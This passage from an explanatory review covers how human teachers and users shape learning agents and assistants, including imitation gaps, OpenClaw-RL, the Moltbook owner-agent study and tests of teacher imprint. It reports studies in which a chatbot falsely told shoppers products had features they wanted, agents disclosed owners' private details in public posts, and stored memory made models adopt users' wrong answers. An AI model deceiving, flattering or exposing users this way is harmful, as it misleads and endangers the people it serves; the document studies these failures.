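|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's choice in random situations | 0.83 | 0.70 |
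| Corrected the agent while it played | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrated, then judged the agent's choice wherever it differed | 0.08 | 0.15 |

When a strict teacher objected to anything but the best action, corrections were no better than demonstrations. Such a teacher steps in as soon as the agent leaves the ideal path, so the agent never gets near danger. Teachers should therefore let the agent go as far as is safe before intervening.

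In the other game, the agent had to fly a bird between pipes and could ask for help wherever the classifier predicted danger. With a lenient teacher, the agent scored −316 when it never asked for help and −125 when the classifier had learned from corrections. When the classifier had learned from demonstrations followed by judgments, the agent scored −373, worse than with no help. The teacher had judged the agent's early moves acceptable, so the classifier did not predict danger there and the agent did not ask for help, even though those moves led to situations that no demonstration covered.

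### When the teacher sees more than the learner

A teacher can also do harm by acting on knowledge the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first needs a code and hides a reward of 1. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and the others a penalty of 2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. The three doors look the same to the learner, so it imitates the teacher by choosing among them at random, and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. It would do better to work out the code for the first door, but the teacher never opens that one.

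Weihs and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfectly trained imitator's policy is the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that look the same to the imitator. They call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the *imitation gap*. Because of this gap, an agent hesitates or guesses where its teacher was decisive, even though the teacher made no mistakes.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, uses a second policy that tries to predict the teacher's actions from what the learner can see:

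loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss

The weight w is close to 1 where the prediction is good, so the learner imitates, and close to 0 where the prediction is poor, so the learner relies on trial and error. Across 13 simulated tasks, this method did better than imitation alone, trial and error alone, or simpler mixtures of the two. It works only if the task supplies its own reward, because the learner has to learn from that reward when it stops imitating.

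A simpler option is to give the teacher a view closer to the learner's. In one of the simulated tasks, learners did best with teachers whose view was most like their own. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* tested this idea with people, who used hand movements to make a simulated robot hand put a mug in a box. Eighteen novices saw the hand in one of three ways: its real shape, 11 bright points on its joints and fingertips, or the same points with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. Four experts saw the real shape.

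The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One received depth camera images and the robot's joint positions. The other received only the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The last two columns give the share of attempts in which the policy put the mug in the box within 20 seconds.

| Operators and their view | Successful demonstrations | Policy with depth camera | Policy with points |
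|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all points highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real shape | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Novices who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted had the most successes, but their demonstrations produced the worst depth-camera policy. When the policy observed the points instead, the same demonstrations produced slightly better results than the other novices' did. Matching what the teacher and the policy saw was not enough by itself, since the group with all points highlighted saw the same points as its policy, which did not improve. Each group had only six novices, so the differences between groups may partly reflect the individuals in them.

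Seeing only what the agent sees can help a person demonstrate a task well, because they then rely on cues that the agent also has. But it can hide mistakes that they need to see when they score the agent. Someone who does both jobs could demonstrate through the robot's cameras and then use extra cameras to judge the results.

### How to look for missed mistakes

One way to check for these mistakes is to show the teacher a sample of behaviour they have already approved, this time from another angle or with the full logs, and count how many approvals they withdraw. OpenAI's white lines are the only real case here, and OpenAI published no figures on how much the lines helped. Adding a second teacher who sees the same camera view is no substitute, because a whole pool of teachers can share a blind spot.

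*Rating after the outcome.* *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training chatbots that advise shoppers. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the shopper needed. A language model supplied the training ratings. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots.

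| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings do not show the difference, because a shopper who has just talked to the chatbot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In one case, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution the customer wanted. This check is the best tested of the four, although the study with people covered only ten shopping scenarios. It is harder to apply when outcomes take months or have many causes.

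*A reviewer with different expertise* may notice what the teacher never thinks to check, but may also simply have other standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found very low agreement among mental-health experts who rated AI responses. Agreement on how well a response kept appropriate boundaries was only 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and responses about suicide and self-harm divided the experts most. A reviewer should therefore name a specific error that someone can verify, instead of giving another score. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something similar, because two people who disagree about the worst fault in a summary may still agree that each has found a real one. Neither study tested whether adding such a reviewer produces a better agent.

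*Sampling rare situations.* Developers can list the situations the agent could meet, count how often each appears in the teacher's data, and start the agent in the ones that hardly appear. Random sampling gave the best results in the fruit game, but the teacher there was simulated and could judge any situation instantly. With a real robot, someone has to stage each situation or build it in simulation, so it makes sense to begin with those where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

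## Personal assistants shaped by one user

People who use a personal assistant rarely set out to train it, but much of what they write can change how it behaves later. The assistant starts as a language model that treats everyone in much the same way. One user can then influence it by four routes:

- *Written instructions* are text that the user writes once and the program places before every conversation, such as "use British spelling".
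- *Stored memory* consists of short notes that a program extracts from past conversations and adds to later ones.
- *Context* is everything else the model reads while it works, including the current conversation and any files it can open.
- *Weight updates* change the model itself through further training on the user's messages.

The first three routes change only the model's input, not the model itself. The routes can produce behaviour that looks the same from outside, but they differ in how fast they work and how easily someone can find and remove their effects.

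| Route | When it takes effect | How to inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | With the next message | Read them | Edit or delete them |
| Stored memory | Once the program has saved a note | Read the notes, if the product shows them | Correct or delete the note |
| Context | Immediately | Read it, though there may be a lot of text | Start a new conversation or close access to the files |
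| Weight updates | After a batch of feedback | Test the assistant's behaviour | Return to an earlier copy of the model |

A program could extract a deleted note again if it still has the old conversation. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the conversations as evidence. It also records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it.

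Returning to an earlier copy of a model also removes everything useful it has learned since. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* by leaving the main model unchanged and training small additions to it, called adapters. Each adapter learns one way of helping, such as being warm or concise, and a program selects adapters to suit each request. Switching them all off restores the original model. These adapters serve every user, but a developer could also give each user a separate adapter and delete it on request.

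### How closely agents resemble their owners

The largest comparison of assistants with their users comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. An owner can chat with the agent, give it access to files and use it for everyday work, so it may have a lot of information about the owner before it posts anything. To register an agent, the owner has to claim it in a tweet, which publicly links the two.

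Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the agents' posts from the network's first week and up to ten recent tweets by each owner. About 1.6 million agents had registered, but only 20,894 had posted. After excluding the tweets owners used to claim their agents, the researchers had 10,659 owner-agent pairs, with 69,559 tweets and 44,588 posts.

They measured 43 features of each owner's tweets and each agent's posts: six of topic, seven of moral and political values, 12 of emotion and 18 of style. For each feature, they ranked the owners and the agents separately and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. After allowing for the number of tests, they found significant correlations for 37 of the 43. The table shows a selection.

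| Feature | Correlation between owners and agents |
|---|---|
| Share of capital letters | 0.174 (the highest) |
| Mentions of cryptocurrency | 0.166 |
| Negative wording | 0.153 |
| Length of posts | 0.139 |
| Left- or right-wing views, as rated by a language model | 0.061 |
| Words expressing anger | 0.031 |
| Words expressing joy | 0.001 (not significant) |
| Hashtags | −0.002 (not significant) |

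These relationships are weak. If we pick two owners at random, a correlation of 0.174 means the owner who uses more capitals also has the agent that uses more capitals roughly 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The median correlation was about 0.07, which corresponds to roughly 52 percent. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because ten tweets give only a rough picture of a person and half of the agents had posted at most twice.

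Owners and agents on Moltbook mostly discuss the same few subjects, so any agent will resemble any owner to some extent. To allow for this, Luo and colleagues reassigned the agents to owners at random 10,000 times. The real pairs had higher correlations than the shuffled ones on all 37 features. When the researchers used a language model to compare whole texts, the similarity was 0.288 for real pairs and 0.205 for random pairs. About 70 percent of the similarity in real pairs is therefore also present in random ones, and the remaining 0.083 is a rough measure of the individual owner's imprint on the agent.

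They also shuffled agents only among owners who wrote about the same combination of topics. Of 30 significant features that did not concern topics, 28 remained significant. An owner and agent who both discuss cryptocurrency therefore share more than the usual tone of people who discuss it.

### Checking for people behind the accounts

The resemblance would be trivial if some owners wrote their agents' posts themselves, so Luo and colleagues checked for signs of human timing. They first removed 942 agents that met at least three of four criteria, such as posting little overnight, and the resemblance remained significant on 36 of the 37 features. When they separately removed 2,142 agents with very irregular gaps between posts, it remained significant on 32. They also split the sample in half in 18 different ways, using signs of automation such as posting volume, and found a significant resemblance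 on between 26 and 36 features in each of the 36 halves.

These checks make it unlikely that a small group of human-run accounts produced the result. However, they would not detect an owner who tells the agent what to write but leaves the timing to the program.

### Whether everyday use caused the resemblance

Luo and colleagues think agents most likely pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it cannot rule out written instructions as the cause. OpenClaw owners can use private configuration files to describe how their agent should behave. The program adds these files to every request, but the researchers could not see them.

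Instead, they used the short public biography that some agents have. Among 5,278 pairs in which the agent had no biography, 33 of the 37 features remained significant and the median correlation was 0.074, slightly higher than in the full sample. However, the agent writes this biography during registration, based on its configuration, so an agent without one may still have detailed private instructions.

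Luo and colleagues' second argument is that pairs that were alike in one respect, such as emotion, also tended to be alike in others, such as style. This would be surprising if owners had set each trait separately, but a single instruction to "write the way I do" could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out such instructions.

The direction of influence is also less certain than the researchers suggest in their introduction, where they write that the owners' tweets all predate the agents and so cannot have been influenced by them. But they collected each owner's most recent tweets on 7 February, several days after the last agent posts in the sample, and did not exclude tweets written after the agent started. An owner who spent that week tweeting about the agent's posts, or quoting them, would look like the source of the agent's habits. Repeating the analysis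 with only the tweets from before each agent's creation would remove this problem.

An experiment could show whether an agent's resemblance to its user comes from written instructions, memory or access to files. Researchers could ask volunteers for three copies of their agents and remove a different one of these from each copy. If the resemblance disappeared with the instructions, everyday use would not be the cause.

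### Private facts in public posts

Luo and colleagues also had a language model check each post for personal information about the owner that was missing from the agent's public biography. For 3,685 agents, or 34.6 percent, it confidently flagged at least one post. About three-quarters of the flagged posts concerned the owner's work, and about a quarter concerned the owner's location. Only 2.4 percent concerned health, but some of these were very specific.

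The researchers read 376 of the flagged posts and judged 12 percent of the flags to be wrong. Some of the "private" details may be public, such as a job listed on the owner's Twitter profile, and the agent may have invented others. Still, close to half of the flagged posts had a negative or mocking tone, so the owners probably had not approved all of them.

Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to reveal information about them. When overall resemblance was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a disclosure was 1.3 percentage points higher. The study suggests marking some of the owner's information as private, so that the agent can use it for tasks but not in public posts.

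### Turning a user's replies into training

In OpenClaw-RL, a user can change an assistant's weights just by talking to it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, start from the observation that a user's next message often contains a judgment of the last answer. The system works as follows:

1. The assistant answers, and the user replies.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and the reply. It votes several times on whether the answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score.
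3. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If so, it condenses the correction into a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.
4. The program adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the assistant would now be to choose each word of its old answer.
5. Training makes the words of well-scored answers more likely and those of badly scored answers less likely. It also moves the assistant's word choices towards those it would make with the hint.
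6. The program updates the weights after every 16 examples, while the assistant stays available.

A single formula combines the score and the hint:

loss = w₁ × score loss + w₂ × hint loss

Both weights are normally 1. If a reply contains no hint, only the score counts.

The hint carries more detail because it affects each word separately. At each position in the answer, the program considers the assistant's four likeliest choices and calculates:

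push = share × limit(ln(p with hint / p without hint), −1, 1)

Here p is the probability of a word, and the share is that word's fraction of the four choices' total probability. Suppose a user objects to bold text, and the hint lowers the probability of the symbol that starts bold text from 30 to 3 percent. The logarithm is about −2.3, which the program limits to −1 so that one hint cannot change the assistant too much. If the symbol's share is 0.3, the push is −0.3, and the assistant becomes less likely to use bold text even when nobody mentions it.

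Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers without the formatting typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first answer suited the user three times in a row. For comparison, they tested Mem0, a program that stores notes without changing the model's weights.

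| Simulated user | OpenClaw-RL, one model for all three users | OpenClaw-RL, separate model for each user | Mem0, separate memory for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

The model that learned from all three users at once was fastest, averaging about 10 sessions. For an assistant that learns from one person, changing the weights took about 15 sessions on average, the same as storing notes. Sharing a model worked well here because each user had a different task and the preferences did not conflict. If two people wanted opposite styles for the same task, a shared model would need some way to tell them apart.

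Using both signals did help. With the shared model, training on scores alone took about 14 sessions and training on hints alone about 30.

These numbers may be too optimistic for real people. Each simulated user had one fixed preference that a simple rule could check, and the student asked for a revision whenever an answer broke the rule. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages in over a million real ChatGPT conversations. About 27 percent of messages started a conversation, 40 percent made a new request, and another 27 percent tried again with some feedback. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. Satisfied users usually move on without saying so, which makes their silence as ambiguous for the judge as a teacher's silence is for a program.

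The judge can also introduce its own errors. If it classifies a blunt writing style as dissatisfaction, it will give low scores to good answers for every blunt user. Developers can find such errors by saving each reply with the score and hint the judge derived from it, much as the DeeChee researchers could compare transcripts with the speech recognizer's output.

Jin and colleagues trained a model on messages from real users. When a user complained about an answer, the model rewrote it using the complaint, and the researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewrite. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original, because some feedback made answers worse. All the users shared one set of weights, and the model received a written summary of the preferences of the user it was answering.

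### Learning by keeping notes

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) describes PAHF, a system that learns about a user by keeping notes, without changing any weights. If a user asks for "my favourite drink" and the notes don't mention one, the agent asks before acting. If it brings the wrong drink, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether each answer or correction contains anything worth keeping and, if so, condenses that into a note. If a similar note exists, the program merges the two. Otherwise it adds a new one.

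The researchers tested PAHF with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. Midway through, they changed every user's preferences. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly in tests without feedback, first after learning the original preferences and again after having a chance to learn the new ones.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
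|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Asks before acting | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Does both (PAHF) | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after users' preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note about someone's favourite drink, it stopped asking and kept acting on the old preference. The same agent improved in the shopping tasks, so outdated notes do not always do this much harm.

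Liang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, an agent that never accepts corrections keeps making mistakes for as long as its notes are out of date, while an agent that accepts them makes about one mistake each time the user's preferences change. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right choice, but real users may just do the task themselves without saying what they wanted.

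Mistakes are also easier to correct in written notes than in a model's weights. If PAHF records "likes cola" when the user only wanted it that day, anyone who reads the notes can find and correct the error. In OpenClaw-RL, the same misunderstanding would be trained into the weights, and someone would have to notice its effects before they could correct it.

### How many choices reveal a person's taste

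A *personalized reward model* predicts how one user would score an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model learns from many people's combined judgments. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads a few of the user's past choices between two answers, writes a short description of the user and a list of weighted criteria, and then scores new answers by those criteria.

They tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The table shows how often it correctly predicted which answer a user preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

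| Past choices per user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

An ordinary reward model, trained on the same kind of data but given no information about the individual, was right 67.2 percent of the time. The personalized model did worse than this when it had only one or two of the person's past choices, and better when it had three. A fourth made no clear difference. On a second dataset, PRISM, the personalized model was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (65.3 percent against 63.3).

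The researchers got their best result on Chatbot Arena, 75.9 percent accuracy, by scoring each answer many times and mixing in scores based on eight similar users. Scores based only on the similar users were 66.9 percent accurate. Like the chess models that start from similar players, a system that relies on similar users may miss whatever is unusual about a new user.

### Which habits users want an assistant to learn

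Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their conversations:

| Aspect | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert level: 60% | Easy for beginners: 24% | 16% |
| Length | Detailed: 50% | Concise: 36% | 14% |
| Tone | Serious and formal: 85% | Casual and humorous: 5% | 11% |
| Structure | Clearly structured: 77% | Free-form: 9% | 14% |

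Nobody asked these people directly what they prefer, so someone who mostly wants help with job applications may seem to prefer formality in general. The table also covers only how people want an assistant to answer, not whether they want it to share their opinions or to write in their style when it posts on their behalf.

How someone writes is a poor guide to what they want to read. A person who types short, careless messages may want long, careful answers. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, built a test with simulated users whose writing style was linked to their preferences at random. In one run, enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers, and in the next, the opposite. An assistant that copied the user's style would do no better on average than one that ignored the user, so an assistant has to learn the connection from feedback.

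The best method chose one style instruction for each simulated user based on their past messages. With the stronger of two language models, it improved answers for 1.79 times as many users as it made them worse for. The other methods did less well, even though each user had only one distinctive trait.

Spohn and colleagues also showed that confidence can easily pass for knowledge of the user in an evaluation. They told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A language model that judged how personal the answers were gave them a score of 1.78, more than twice the 0.81 it gave ordinary answers.

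Someone training an assistant benefits from sorting what a user reveals by how the assistant should use it. Preferences about form, such as length and tone, can shape most answers. Facts about the user's life can help with tasks but may not belong in public. The assistant should use a mistaken belief only to work out what to explain, and should not adopt it.

### When memory makes an assistant agree with mistakes

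*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored memory increases sycophancy, using 398 questions from science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model generated a misconception that would lead a user to a particular wrong answer, then simulated a conversation in which the user expressed it. The researchers later asked a model the original question, giving it either the full conversation or only the notes that a memory program had extracted from it.

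The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
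| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested agreed with users' errors more often when they had stored notes. On moral dilemmas, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.6 percent of the time with the full conversation and 40.2 percent of the time with Mem0.

This probably happens because the programs save what the user said and drop the assistant's objections. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). Criticism helped more with Zep, where the rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent. When the user accepted the criticism and admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent. A user who realizes they were wrong should therefore tell the assistant so, instead of just ending the conversation.

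Memory also passed on users' correct beliefs. When the simulated user was right, notes led models to correct 72 to 87 percent of their wrong answers to moral questions. The notes seem to pull the model towards whatever the user believes. Bensal and colleagues reduced the sycophancy by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. Neither change made the memory worse at recalling facts.

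The moral results are harder to interpret than the scientific ones. The researchers used dilemmas on which most people agree, but a user may want the assistant to respect their moral views. The small rise on factual questions is clearer evidence of harm, because no user benefits from a wrong answer about medicine.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 students, who asked about 90 questions each on average. They then asked several models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and had a language model judge whether the advice was too agreeable. Memory profiles, which condense a user's history, increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

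Some of the increase did not depend on the particular user. Llama 4 Scout became 25 percent more agreeable with a student's real conversations and 15 percent more agreeable with artificial ones that came from no user. A long conversation can make a model more compliant in general, so comparing the assistant only with a fresh copy would overstate the user's influence.

The students also rated political explanations written by two of the models. The explanations matched a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent.

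Failure rates depend heavily on how a test tries to elicit the failure. In *PersistBench* (2026), models endorsed beliefs stated in their stored notes in 92 percent of cases on average, far more often than in Bensal and colleagues' test. With memory turned off, the models failed much less often but still had some tendency to agree.

### Telling a preference from a false belief

A good test of a personal assistant has to penalize both repeating the user's mistakes and ignoring what the assistant remembers about the user, because an assistant that ignored its memory would never repeat those mistakes but would be useless. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) does this with separate rules for two kinds of question. In the first, decisive evidence contradicts the user's preference, and the assistant fails if it recommends the user's favourite anyway, though it may mention the favourite's advantages. In the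 second, the preference is relevant, and the assistant has to use it and give the right recommendation.

*PairPref* (2026) examines a different mistake, that of applying a genuine preference in a situation it does not suit. It keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances, so any difference in the answer shows how the model responded to that change.

Someone who wants to check their own assistant can combine these ideas. The examples in the table are invented.

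| What the memory contains | What the user asks | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes short answers | How to boil an egg | Answer briefly |
| The user likes short answers | Which medicines are dangerous to combine with a new prescription | Give the full list |
| The user believes antibiotics cure colds | What to take for a cold | Correct the belief |
| The user once believed this but has retracted it | What to take for a cold | Answer without relying on the old belief |
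| The user is allergic to penicillin | What to ask the doctor about an infection | Mention the allergy |

A developer should ask the assistant each question three times: without memory, with its stored notes, and with the full conversation the notes came from. If the answer is wrong every time, memory is not the cause. If it is wrong only with the notes, the program that writes them has probably left out a correction or a retraction, which the developer can check by reading the notes. If it is wrong with both the notes and the full conversation, better notes will not be enough, because the model gives the user's opinion too much weight even when the conversation includes the objections.

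## How to test an agent for its teacher's habits

An agent can agree with its teacher because it learned the teacher's habits, because they are both right, or because it already behaved that way before training. Telling these apart requires comparisons with other people and with agents that other people trained. When several teachers are available, the procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, record each teacher's own choices on a common set of cases.
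2. Keep the cases on which the teachers differ.
3. Train several copies of the same starting agent on each teacher's signals.
4. Compare every agent's choices with every teacher's choices.
5. Test the agents on held-out teachers, who are people whose data played no part in training.
6. Look for the cause of any gap.

### Recording the teachers' choices

Each teacher has to answer the test cases before starting to work with the agent. Otherwise, some of the agreement between teacher and agent may come from the teacher picking up the agent's habits. The test cases should also stay out of the training data, so the agent can't do well by memorizing them. Each teacher should answer alone, then answer some of the cases again on another day to separate habits from noise.

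The test needs cases in which the habit would affect the choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the features that vary between the options a dataset's "measurable preferences". If both answers in every pair use bullet points, a teacher's choices can't show whether they like bullet points. The paper compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose creators had both asked people to start conversations about values. The paired answers in PRISM differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differed more in topic and values. The same teacher could therefore seem to have different habits in each dataset.

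The records also have to show who made each choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of ratings, originally included only the average of five annotators' scores. Nobody could have tested for an individual's influence until an update added the separate ratings.

Checking whether the teachers differ consistently is useful before training any agents. Chen and colleagues tested this with four annotators by randomly shuffling the annotators' names among the four explanations of each item, 5,000 times. Features such as length and use of negation differed far more between annotators under the real names than under the shuffled ones. If the real differences had been no larger than the shuffled ones, there would have been no detectable habits in these features for an agent to learn.

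### A worked example with four teachers

Suppose four teachers, A to D, each choose between two options in a large set of cases, and they disagree on 200 of them. Several copies of an agent learn from each teacher. The table gives invented results for the 200 disputed cases, averaged over the copies.

| Agents trained by | Agree with A | Agree with B | Agree with C | Agree with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
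| A | **76%** | 64% | 70% | 61% |
| B | 63% | **73%** | 71% | 62% |
| C | 66% | 65% | **79%** | 60% |
| D | 67% | 66% | 77% | **68%** |

On average, the agents agree with their own teacher on 74 percent of the disputed cases and with the other teachers on 66 percent, so the average imprint is 8 percentage points. The second figure is well above half because in most of these cases one teacher disagrees with the other three, so an agent that sides with the majority agrees with most of the teachers.

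D's agents agree with D 68 percent of the time and with C 70 percent of the time, so their imprint is 68 − 70 = −2 points. Even so, they agree with D more often than other people's agents do, at 68 percent against 61 percent. By this comparison, D's influence is 7 points. The imprint is negative because all the agents agree with C fairly often, perhaps because C's choices are close to what the starting agent did anyway. It is best to report both numbers, because the imprint describes whom an agent resembles, while the lead over other people's agents is better evidence of what the teacher changed.

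A shuffling test shows how easily luck could produce the 8 points. It leaves the agents and the teachers' choices unchanged but pairs the groups of agents with the teachers in every possible way, one group per teacher. With four teachers, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements. The average agreement between paired agents and teachers is 74 percent in the real arrangement and 71.5 percent in the next best one. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the real one, where agreement is at least as high as in the real one. No other arrangement reaches 74 percent, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

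This is the smallest p-value possible with four teachers, however strong the imprint is. If one other arrangement had done equally well, the p-value would have been 2/24, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Teachers | Arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 |

More test cases make each percentage more precise, but only more teachers increase the number of ways to match agents with teachers. The Moltbook study could reassign agents to owners 10,000 times because it had over 10,000 agent-owner pairs.

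### Why each teacher needs several training runs

Two agents trained on identical data can behave differently, because training usually starts from random numbers or presents the data in random order. Suppose the imprint varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the true imprint were zero, a single copy would still show an imprint of 8 points or more about one time in eleven. The average of nine copies has a standard deviation of 6/√9 = 2 points, so an average that high would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

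Training more copies of an agent on the same teacher's data does not make up for having too few teachers. All the copies trained on A's data share whatever was unusual about that data, such as a session in which A was in a hurry. The shuffling test should therefore move A's copies as one group. Shuffling 20 agents separately would produce a tiny p-value, but that could mean only that different data produced different agents.

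When a person teaches an agent live, retraining on the recorded signals measures only the variation caused by randomness in the training program. People also teach differently from day to day and react to what the agent does, so measuring that variation too requires each teacher to teach a second agent from the beginning.

### Testing on people who did not teach the agent

A held-out teacher test shows how well the agent's learning carries over to other people. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is a good example of how to run one, although the language model it tested, BERT, is now old.

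Researchers studied three datasets written by paid annotators. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, the annotator read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few annotators wrote most of the questions in the first two datasets. The researchers asked whether a model trained on this data learned the task or the habits of those few people.

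The first experiment added a label to each example showing who wrote it. The label contains no information about science or everyday life, so it can help only if annotators differ in ways that predict the answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without label | Accuracy with label |
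|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Next, they removed the labels and trained the model to identify each dataset's five most productive annotators from the text alone. The most productive OpenBookQA annotator had written 24 percent of the examples, and the model recognized that person's work with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1. Scores for the top CommonsenseQA annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, while those for MNLI were below 0.5.

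For the held-out test, they trained the model without any examples by five less productive annotators, then tested it on those examples. They compared the result with a random split of the same size, in which the same people wrote training and test examples. They made this comparison for five groups of annotators in each dataset.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, by group |
|---|---|
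| OpenBookQA | −12 to −23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | −5 to +3 points |

The 23-point drop comes from a small test. That group wrote only 0.8 percent of OpenBookQA, or about 44 questions, so each question counts for more than 2 points. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five OpenBookQA groups, which is hard to explain by chance results on a few questions.

These results also show why it helps to repeat runs. For one CommonsenseQA group, the average change over nine repetitions was +1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 10.8, so a single run could easily have suggested that the model did 10 points better or worse on new people.

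### Separating an annotator's style from difficulty

A model may have low accuracy on a new annotator's questions because they are hard for any model, or because it is unfamiliar with how that annotator writes. To distinguish between these explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of that person's examples into the training data. They removed the same number of other examples to keep the amount of training data constant.

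Training a model on a small sample of a person's questions should raise its accuracy on the rest if their style was unfamiliar, but should not help much if the questions are just hard. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five top annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed in MNLI, which suggests that differences between annotators there came mostly from how difficult their examples were.

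"Style" here includes subject matter as well as phrasing, since an annotator may repeat both and the added examples would teach the model about both. The samples were also not tiny. For the most productive CommonsenseQA annotator, 10 percent is about 190 questions.

The same experiment works for other agents. If a robot does badly with a new operator's way of arranging the kitchen, testers can replace a few of its old demonstrations with ones from that operator. If the robot then quickly improves at the operator's other kitchen tasks, that would suggest it did badly because the operator's habits were unfamiliar.

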